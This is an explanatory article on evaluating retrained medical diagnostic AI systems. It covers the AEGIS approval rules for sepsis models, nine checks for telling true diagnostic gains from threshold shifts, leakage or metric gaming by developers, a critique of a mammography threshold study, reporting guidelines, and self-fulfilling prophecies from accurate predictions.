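AEGIS is their attempt to turn such a plan into a procedure that software can carry out. It tests each retrained model on a fixed set of patients and applies a list of rules in order. In their example, which predicts sepsis, the main rules are:

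- If sensitivity is below 65%, reject the new model.
- If sensitivity is below 66%, specificity is below 60%, or sensitivity has fallen more than 1.5 percentage points below the first model's, send the new model to clinicians for review.
- If the new data differ moderately from the old, approve the model with conditions.
- If none of these applies, approve it.

A separate alarm warns that the model already in use may be unsafe. It can go off even when a new model is fit for release, because the old one may be failing on current patients.

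Comparing each update with the first model matters because small losses can add up. If each update only had to come within 1.5 percentage points of the previous one, five updates could lower sensitivity from 72.3% to 64.8%, and only the last would require a review, because it fell below the floor. If each update were compared with the first model instead, the second such loss would trigger a review.

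Afdideh and colleagues tested the procedure on records from the 2019 sepsis competition, with 4,067 patients in the fixed test set. They retrained the model ten times and deliberately introduced faults in some of the later rounds:

| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First model | 72.3% | 93.3% | 0.922 | Approve |
| 6 | Patients from a second hospital | 80.9% | 88.1% | 0.922 | Approve with conditions |
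| 7 | Training data contaminated with the second hospital's | 70.2% | 95.0% | 0.922 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 69.7% | 95.6% | 0.920 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Clean records | 82.4% | 85.6% | 0.919 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | 99.9% | 0.912 | Reject, with alarm |

The last round shows why a plan needs a minimum sensitivity. The model rarely gave a positive result by then, so it had hardly any false positives but missed more than half the cases. Its AUC had fallen by only 0.01, so a rule based on the AUC might have accepted it. A rule that rewarded fewer false positives would have ranked it first.

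AEGIS approved the round 8 model even though it was less sensitive than the round 7 model and 2.6 points below the reference. Afdideh and colleagues write that it passed all the checks, which doesn't seem to fit the reason they give for sending the round 7 model to review.

The rules also limit missed cases much more tightly than false alarms. In round 9, the false-positive rate was 14.4%, more than twice that of the first model, and AEGIS approved the new model without conditions because specificity was still far above 60%. A hospital could reasonably prefer this balance for sepsis, but nurses would have to answer twice as many false alarms after an update that had passed every test. Afdideh and colleagues describe all their limits as illustrative and expect real ones to come from a proper risk analysis.

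These rounds mostly confirm that the software follows its rules, since the researchers designed the faults to trigger particular decisions. They also ran a fairer test of the part that detects changes in the data. This part compares the distributions of 34 variables, such as vital signs, between old and new patients. In batches of 500 or more patients, it flagged every batch from the second hospital and gave no false alarms on batches from the first. It was much less reliable in batches of 25.

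However, this detector monitors only the model's input data. It can't detect whether the same vital signs have come to mean something different, for example because doctors now treat infections earlier. A change in the data also doesn't show how many cases the model is now missing. A hospital can learn that only by following up patients, including some whom the system didn't flag.

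## How evaluators can tell exploitation from better diagnosis

When an update reduces false positives, a hospital needs to know whether the system now tells sick people from healthy ones better or merely flags fewer people. An evaluator can find out with the nine checks below, done roughly in this order. The checks need different data, so a hospital should ask the manufacturer for all of it before signing a contract.

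| Check | Data needed | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the rules beforehand | A dated plan | Thresholds and exclusions chosen after the results | A bad plan; earlier test runs |
| 2. Match the false-positive rate | Both systems' scores for the same patients | A moved threshold sold as a better system | Leaked inputs |
| 3. Ask whether the claim is possible | Two published operating points | Reporting errors | False claims that are consistent |
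| 4. Vary costs and prevalence | Sensitivity and false-positive rate | Gains that depend on one cost ratio | Inflated sensitivity or specificity |
| 5. Plot calibration and scores | Each patient's score and outcome | Penalties built into the scores | Errors in small groups |
| 6. Count undecided cases | Everyone who entered the test | Dropped difficult cases | Patients turned away earlier |
| 7. Test once on sealed data | Patients from a new hospital | Tuning to the test set | Trouble at the next hospital |
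| 8. Date every input | Time stamps and the program | Leakage | False records |
| 9. Follow patients | Outcomes, including those of unflagged patients | Missed cases and harm | Harm that appears later |

### 1. Fix the rules before the test

Before anyone runs the system on the test patients, the evaluator writes down the threshold, the relative weights of missed cases and false positives used to set it, the reasons for excluding a patient, and how undecided results will be handled. The evaluator then gives a dated copy to someone outside the company. The clinic's plan might weight a missed case the same as 20 false positives, set the threshold at 1.80 on that basis, and exclude only people who never had a biopsy or follow-up. If another threshold works better, the developer can still report it as a finding to test on new patients.

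A threshold set in a plan can still be poor, as it was for the CT system that flagged no slices. The plan doesn't show how often the developer had already tried the system on the same patients, so the evaluator should also ask for a log of every run.

### 2. Compare the systems at the same false-positive rate

Suppose two companies each offer the clinic an update. Update A only moves the threshold from 1.0 to 2.0. Update B keeps the threshold at 1.0 but raises the mean score of diseased patients from 2 to 2.5.

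| | Old system | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Cases found | 84 | 50 | 93 |
| False positives | 1,571 | 225 | 1,571 |
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 97.3% | 84.2% |
| Cases found at a 2.3% false-positive rate | 50 | 50 | 69 |

The last row shows that B improved diagnosis and A did not, even though accuracy rose greatly with A and barely with B. To fill in that row, the evaluator sets each system's threshold so that it flags 2.3% of healthy people, then counts the diseased people it flags. Update A finds 50 cases, the same number the old system would find with a stricter threshold, while B finds 19 more.

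In the clinic, the matching threshold is 2.0 for all three systems because healthy people's scores haven't changed. Two real products may use different scales, in which case their thresholds will differ even though their false-positive rates match.

Evaluators should compare the systems at the false-positive rate the hospital expects to use, plus one or two others in case the ROC curves cross. At 15.9%, the old system and A both find 84 cases and B finds 93, so B is better at both rates. Evaluators should also test the old and new systems on the same patients. Otherwise, a developer could produce B's advantage by testing the new system on patients with more advanced disease.

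### 3. Ask whether the claimed change is possible

A single change of threshold can't reduce both false positives and missed cases if the cases and scores stay the same, because raising the threshold can only remove flags and lowering it can only add them. If a report lists a drop in both, either the cases or the scores changed, or the report contains a mistake. An evaluator can check this using only the published figures.

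In *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, a mammography study from Moscow, Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) used data from 663,606 women whose mammograms had been analyzed by one of three AI programs, in seven versions altogether. For each version, they compared the threshold with the highest Youden's index to one chosen by their new method. According to the abstract, the new method brought a "threefold reduction in false-positive rates" and halved the false-negative rates.

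The reported "reduction" in false positives can't be right, because only the threshold had changed and the rest of the paper contradicts it. Averaged over the seven versions, sensitivity rose from 64% to 87% and specificity fell from 80% to 49%, so the false-positive rate rose from 20% to 51%. The abstract includes the lower specificity, and according to the discussion, the method triples the number of false positives. Somebody evidently wrote "reduction" instead of "increase".

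Two of the seven versions have further problems:

| | Youden threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | New threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI #2, version 3 | 0.44 | 60% | 79% | 0.19 | 99% | 50% |
| AI #3 | 0.20 | 68% | 75% | 0.6 | 85% | 49% |

For AI #3, the threshold goes up, yet the program finds more cases and flags more healthy women. That is impossible if it flags women who score above the threshold. The new threshold may be a misprint for 0.06, which would fit both increases.

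For version 3 of AI #2, Youden's index is 0.39 at the threshold that is supposed to maximise it and 0.49 at the new threshold. So either the Youden threshold is wrong or one of the sensitivity or specificity percentages is. An error in the 99% sensitivity would matter because the abstract gives it as the highest the method achieved, and no other version exceeded 91%.

The new method borrows the name of net benefit but calculates something else. Pamova and colleagues draw two curves. One is true positives minus weighted true negatives, and the other is false positives minus weighted false negatives, so false positives count in its favour. The threshold is where the curves cross. If both weights are 1, the condition for crossing is

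TP − TN = FP − FN

which rearranges to TP + FN = FP + TN. That says only that there are as many sick people as healthy ones, which is true at every threshold or at none. The paper doesn't state the weights it used. Whatever they were, specificity came out between 48% and 51% for all seven versions, so the method set every program to flag about half of the healthy women.

A hospital might still want that trade. In 10,000 women with the study's 2.9% prevalence, the average change would find about 67 more cases and produce 3,000 more false positives, or about 45 for each additional case. Pamova and colleagues defend the trade using Russian treatment costs. The visit and tests after a false positive cost about 1,930 rubles, and treating breast cancer costs some 248,000 rubles more at stage 3 than at stage 1. If every missed cancer progressed from stage 1 to stage 3, finding one would save enough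 to cover nearly 130 false positives. That assumption is generous, but the cost argument doesn't depend on the faulty abstract.

The study's definition of a case is weaker. A woman had "pathology" if her radiologist's report rated the images as suspicious or worse, so the programs' "missed cancers" are disagreements with a radiologist, not cancers confirmed by biopsy. Pamova and colleagues also used McNemar's test to compare the two sets of flags and got p-values below 0.0001 throughout. With so many women, the test was almost certain to detect a difference in whom the two thresholds flag, but it doesn't show which threshold is better.

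### 4. Vary the cost ratio and the prevalence

Update A does not improve diagnosis, but it may still help the clinic. The next table gives net benefit per 10,000 people, expressed as the equivalent number of cases found with no false positives. Each system keeps the threshold shown while the cost ratio varies.

| | Cost ratio 5 | Cost ratio 20 | Cost ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, threshold 1.0 | −230 | 5 | 68 |
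| Update A, threshold 2.0 | 5 | 39 | 48 |
| Update B, threshold 1.0 | −221 | 14 | 77 |
| Update B, threshold 2.0 | 24 | 58 | 67 |
| Flag everybody | −1,880 | −395 | 1 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a cost ratio of 20, A does more for the clinic than B does with the old threshold. The clinic's threshold was too low for that ratio. A corrects it, and a clinic that buys B should reset it. But A does worse than the old system once a missed case counts as much as about 39 false positives, whereas B at the old threshold does better than the old system at every ratio. An update that does better at some ratios and worse at others has probably just moved along the old ROC curve, though crossing ROC curves can produce the same pattern.

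At a cost ratio of 5, flagging nobody would be better than either the old system or B at threshold 1.0. A manufacturer that compares its update only with the previous version would miss this.

Prevalence needs the same treatment. Liu, Wei and Lehmann, in *Applicability Area* (2023), point out that a decision curve varies the threshold but holds prevalence constant, although prevalence differs between hospitals. They calculate the range of prevalence within which a system beats both flagging nobody and flagging everybody. If r is the cost ratio and the test itself costs nothing, the range runs from

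false-positive rate / (false-positive rate + r × sensitivity)

to

specificity / (specificity + r × (1 − sensitivity))

(The preprint also includes a cost for the test, but gives it the wrong sign in both formulas.) When r is 20, the old system is useful if between 0.9% and 21% of people have the disease. The clinic's 1% is just inside that range. Update A shifts the range down to 0.2–8.9%. Update B, at threshold 1.0, widens the old range to 0.8–39%.

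Liu and colleagues add up these ranges over all thresholds to get one score for each model. In one diabetes dataset, the best model by their score ranked only 23rd by AUC. But a model can get a high score from combinations of prevalence and threshold that no hospital would have. It is more useful for a buyer to check whether the local prevalence lies inside the model's range.

In a 2026 editorial, *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues say that researchers rarely report net benefit at clinically relevant thresholds and for each plausible prevalence, though they call doing so an "obvious and reasonable practice". They also warn that sensitivity and specificity can change with the mix of patients. The formulas above assume that both stay fixed, so the range is only a first estimate.

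### 5. Inspect calibration and the scores themselves

If the evaluator can get every patient's score and outcome, two plots can show much of what a pair of percentages leaves out. Van Calster and colleagues consider both plots essential, along with the AUC and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit.

A calibration plot compares reported risks with the share of patients who had the disease. It can reveal a false-positive penalty in the training loss, because patients will have the disease more often than their reported risks imply.

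Many calibration plots divide patients into ten equal groups by reported risk. That would be far too coarse in the clinic, where the top group of 1,000 people would contain about 75 of the 100 cases, with individual risks from 2% to well over 50%. At a cost ratio of 20, the break-even probability is 4.8%, which falls inside that group, and a single dot on the plot can't show whether the probabilities near 4.8% are right. For this reason, Cabitza and colleagues recommend checking calibration near the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues suggest drawing a smoothed curve with confidence intervals instead of using groups. They advise against the older practice of relying on a significance test, which may miss serious errors in a small sample and flag trivial ones in a large sample.

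The other plot shows the distribution of scores separately for people with and without the disease. For update A, the distributions look the same as the old system's, but the threshold is further to the right. For update B, the diseased group's scores have moved away from the healthy group's.

This plot may also show scores bunched next to the threshold. Suppose a company lowers every score between 1.0 and 1.1 to just under 1.0. The official threshold is still 1.0, but the clinic now has 228 fewer false positives and misses two or three more cases. The number of healthy people scoring between 0.9 and 1.0 rises from 251 to 479, while the number between 1.0 and 1.1 falls from 228 to zero, so a histogram would show a sharp drop at 1.0.

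Pile-up tests are not an established method for auditing diagnostic AI. Van Calster and colleagues recommend the plot but give no test for pile-ups, and the reporting checklists discussed below don't include one. Without a validation study, the test's false-alarm rate is unknown, and rounding or a harmless rescaling of scores may also cause clusters. A company could also avoid the cliff by subtracting 0.1 from every score, which has the same effect on the flags. A pile-up is therefore a reason to ask the manufacturer how it produces the scores, but the absence of one is only weak evidence against exploitation.

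### 6. Count the undecided cases

The evaluator should account for everyone who entered the test. For the clinic's rule with two thresholds, that means reporting a sensitivity between 73% and 92%, depending on what the second tests find, instead of the 90% found by leaving out undecided cases. To compare two systems, the evaluator also needs to know how many second tests each requires.

If a technician discards blurred images before the software analyses them, those patients will be missing from the software's records, which will show no undecided cases. The evaluator should therefore compare the number of images analysed with the number of patients who came to the clinic.

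### 7. Test once on sealed data from a new hospital

In the decisive test, someone other than the developer holds the patients' outcomes and runs the system once. The patients should come from a hospital whose data was not used to train the system or choose its threshold. Cabitza and colleagues complain that many researchers instead test the model on patients set aside from the hospital that supplied the training data. They regard such results as an upper limit on how well the model will perform at other hospitals.

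Testing on data from one new hospital is much better than testing on none, but one hospital can't represent all the others. A sealed test set also becomes less useful with repeated use, because each time a developer learns its score and tries again, the set becomes a little more like training data.

Results need confidence intervals, which are wide when a disease is rare. At a 2.3% false-positive rate, the old system finds 50 of 100 cases (95% interval 40% to 60%) and B finds 69 (59% to 77%). The intervals overlap slightly, but both systems were tested on the same patients, so the evaluator can examine the cases on which they disagree. If B finds the same 50 cases and 19 more, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

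With 20 cases, B would find about four more than the old system. Even if the two were equally good, four disagreements would all favour the same system one time in eight. Finding 20 cases already requires about 2,000 people at the clinic's prevalence. Measuring a sensitivity of around 50% to within five percentage points takes about 380 cases, or 38,000 people, each of whom needs a biopsy or long follow-up. Few hospitals could do this alone. Extra cases from elsewhere would reduce the margin of error, but only if they are as hard to detect as the clinic's own.

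### 8. Check that every input existed in time

A system with leakage can pass all the checks described so far, because leakage raises the whole ROC curve. It may even pass a sealed test at a new hospital if that hospital's old records contain the same clues.

The evaluator has to list every input and find out when it became available, as the timing check in LeakBench does. If a score is meant to help a doctor decide whether to order a biopsy, a note that the biopsy is already booked should count as a leak. With images, the evaluator should look for marks or labels that a radiologist added after reading the image.

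The safest method is to run the system on new patients without showing anyone the results, and to store each score before the outcome is known so that later information can't leak into it. This is slow, especially in screening, where some outcomes take years to emerge.

### 9. Follow the patients, including those without a flag

Missed cases come to light much later than false positives, and some never do. If a clinic examined only the people the AI flagged, it would never record a missed case, and the AI's sensitivity would appear to be 100% at any threshold.

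To find out how many cases the system misses, the hospital has to examine some of the people the system cleared. With update A, there are 9,725 of them, including 50 with the disease. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about five cases. From five cases, the hospital could conclude only that the system was missing between about 16 and 113 in total.

The clinic can do better by sampling more heavily where missed cases are likely. About 1,380 people score between 1.0 and 2.0, and 34 of them have the disease, so examining 500 people from this group would reveal about 12 cases. The clinic would still need a smaller sample from below 1.0, where the other 16 cases are, and would have to weight the two samples by the size of the groups they represent. If a biopsy is too dangerous for people with low scores, a cancer registry may later reveal the missed cases that someone eventually diagnoses.

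### What the reporting guidelines require

Evaluators can do most of these checks only if researchers publish the necessary details. Three sets of guidance cover what to report, and none prescribes a threshold or a cost ratio.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 reporting items for papers on prediction models. One item requires researchers who develop a model to explain how and why they chose any thresholds. Oddly, it doesn't apply to papers that only evaluate an existing model, though researchers may choose a new threshold there too. In both kinds of paper, researchers must report when each input was measured, why the sample was large enough, why they left out any data, and the confidence intervals. If they gave rare cases extra weight, they must say so and report any later recalibration. Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist covers how to report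 a study, not how to carry it out.

Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* with more than 240 experts and other stakeholders. Under STARD-AI, researchers should define and justify each cut-off and state whether they specified it in advance or found it by exploring the data. The earlier STARD guideline already includes this requirement (EQUATOR Network, *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*). Researchers following STARD-AI should also report the full two-by-two table or the distribution of results, how they handled undecided results, and confidence intervals.

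A reporting checklist is useful only if someone reads the answers. In one research team's copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the line for the cut-off gives a paragraph number, but the lines for intended sample size, error analysis and adverse events are blank.

Evaluators can use PROBAST+AI to judge whether a study is likely to be biased. It has 16 questions about developing a model and 18 about evaluating one. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that used it, describes four areas, none specifically about thresholds: participants and data, inputs, outcome, and analysis. These areas cover whether inputs are available when doctors would use the model, whether the sample is large enough, and whether data have leaked.

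A paper can meet all of TRIPOD+AI's and STARD-AI's requirements and still use a threshold that is wrong for a particular hospital. The hospital can at least use the details in the paper to check whether the threshold is wrong for it.

### When a check becomes a target

Developers who expect a comparison at a false-positive rate of 2.3% can train the system to do well there and neglect its performance at other rates. This is no problem for a hospital that operates at 2.3%, but the result could mislead one that operates at 10%. An evaluator can guard against this by writing several rates into the evaluation plan and keeping them secret until the developer has submitted the final version of the system.

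Calibration alone is even easier to satisfy. If 1% of a clinic's patients have a disease, a program that gives every patient a 1% risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling who has it. Counting undecided cases as errors can also backfire, by encouraging developers to make the system guess when a second scan would be safer.

Each check can catch some exploits that the others miss. For example, the program that always reports 1% fails when the evaluator compares it with another system at a matched false-positive rate. This works only if evaluators keep the results separate, as in LeakBench, instead of adding them into one score.

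### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Even a system whose predictions remain accurate in use can make patients worse off. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those whom a model predicts will live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

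The paper gives no survival figures for this example, but invented ones show how the AUC behaves. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind:

| Alive after six months | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated | Everyone treated, extra care for fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 50 | 30 | 65 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

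In the middle column, 20 more patients die and the model's AUC goes up, because the two groups now differ more. In the last column, the hospital uses the same predictions to help the patients at greatest risk. Fifteen more patients survive, and the AUC falls almost to chance level. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would choose the harmful policy over the helpful one.

Calibration doesn't settle the matter either. The model predicted that 50 of the patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, which is wrong in both new situations. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for decisions, because it can't have changed what happened to anyone. The proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody, and they establish that such harm is possible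 but not how often it occurs.

The results also concern predictions of future outcomes. Diagnosis differs because a treatment decision can't change whether a tumour was present at the time of the scan, but it can change whether anyone finds it. If the system clears a person and nobody examines them, they will look like a correct negative even if they have a tumour.

Sepsis warnings are closer to the radiotherapy example. If an alarm leads a doctor to give antibiotics in time and sepsis never develops, the record shows a false positive, and penalizing the system for it would penalize a success. To tell such alarms from useless ones, the hospital would have to compare patients' outcomes with and without the system, for instance by introducing it ward by ward in random order.
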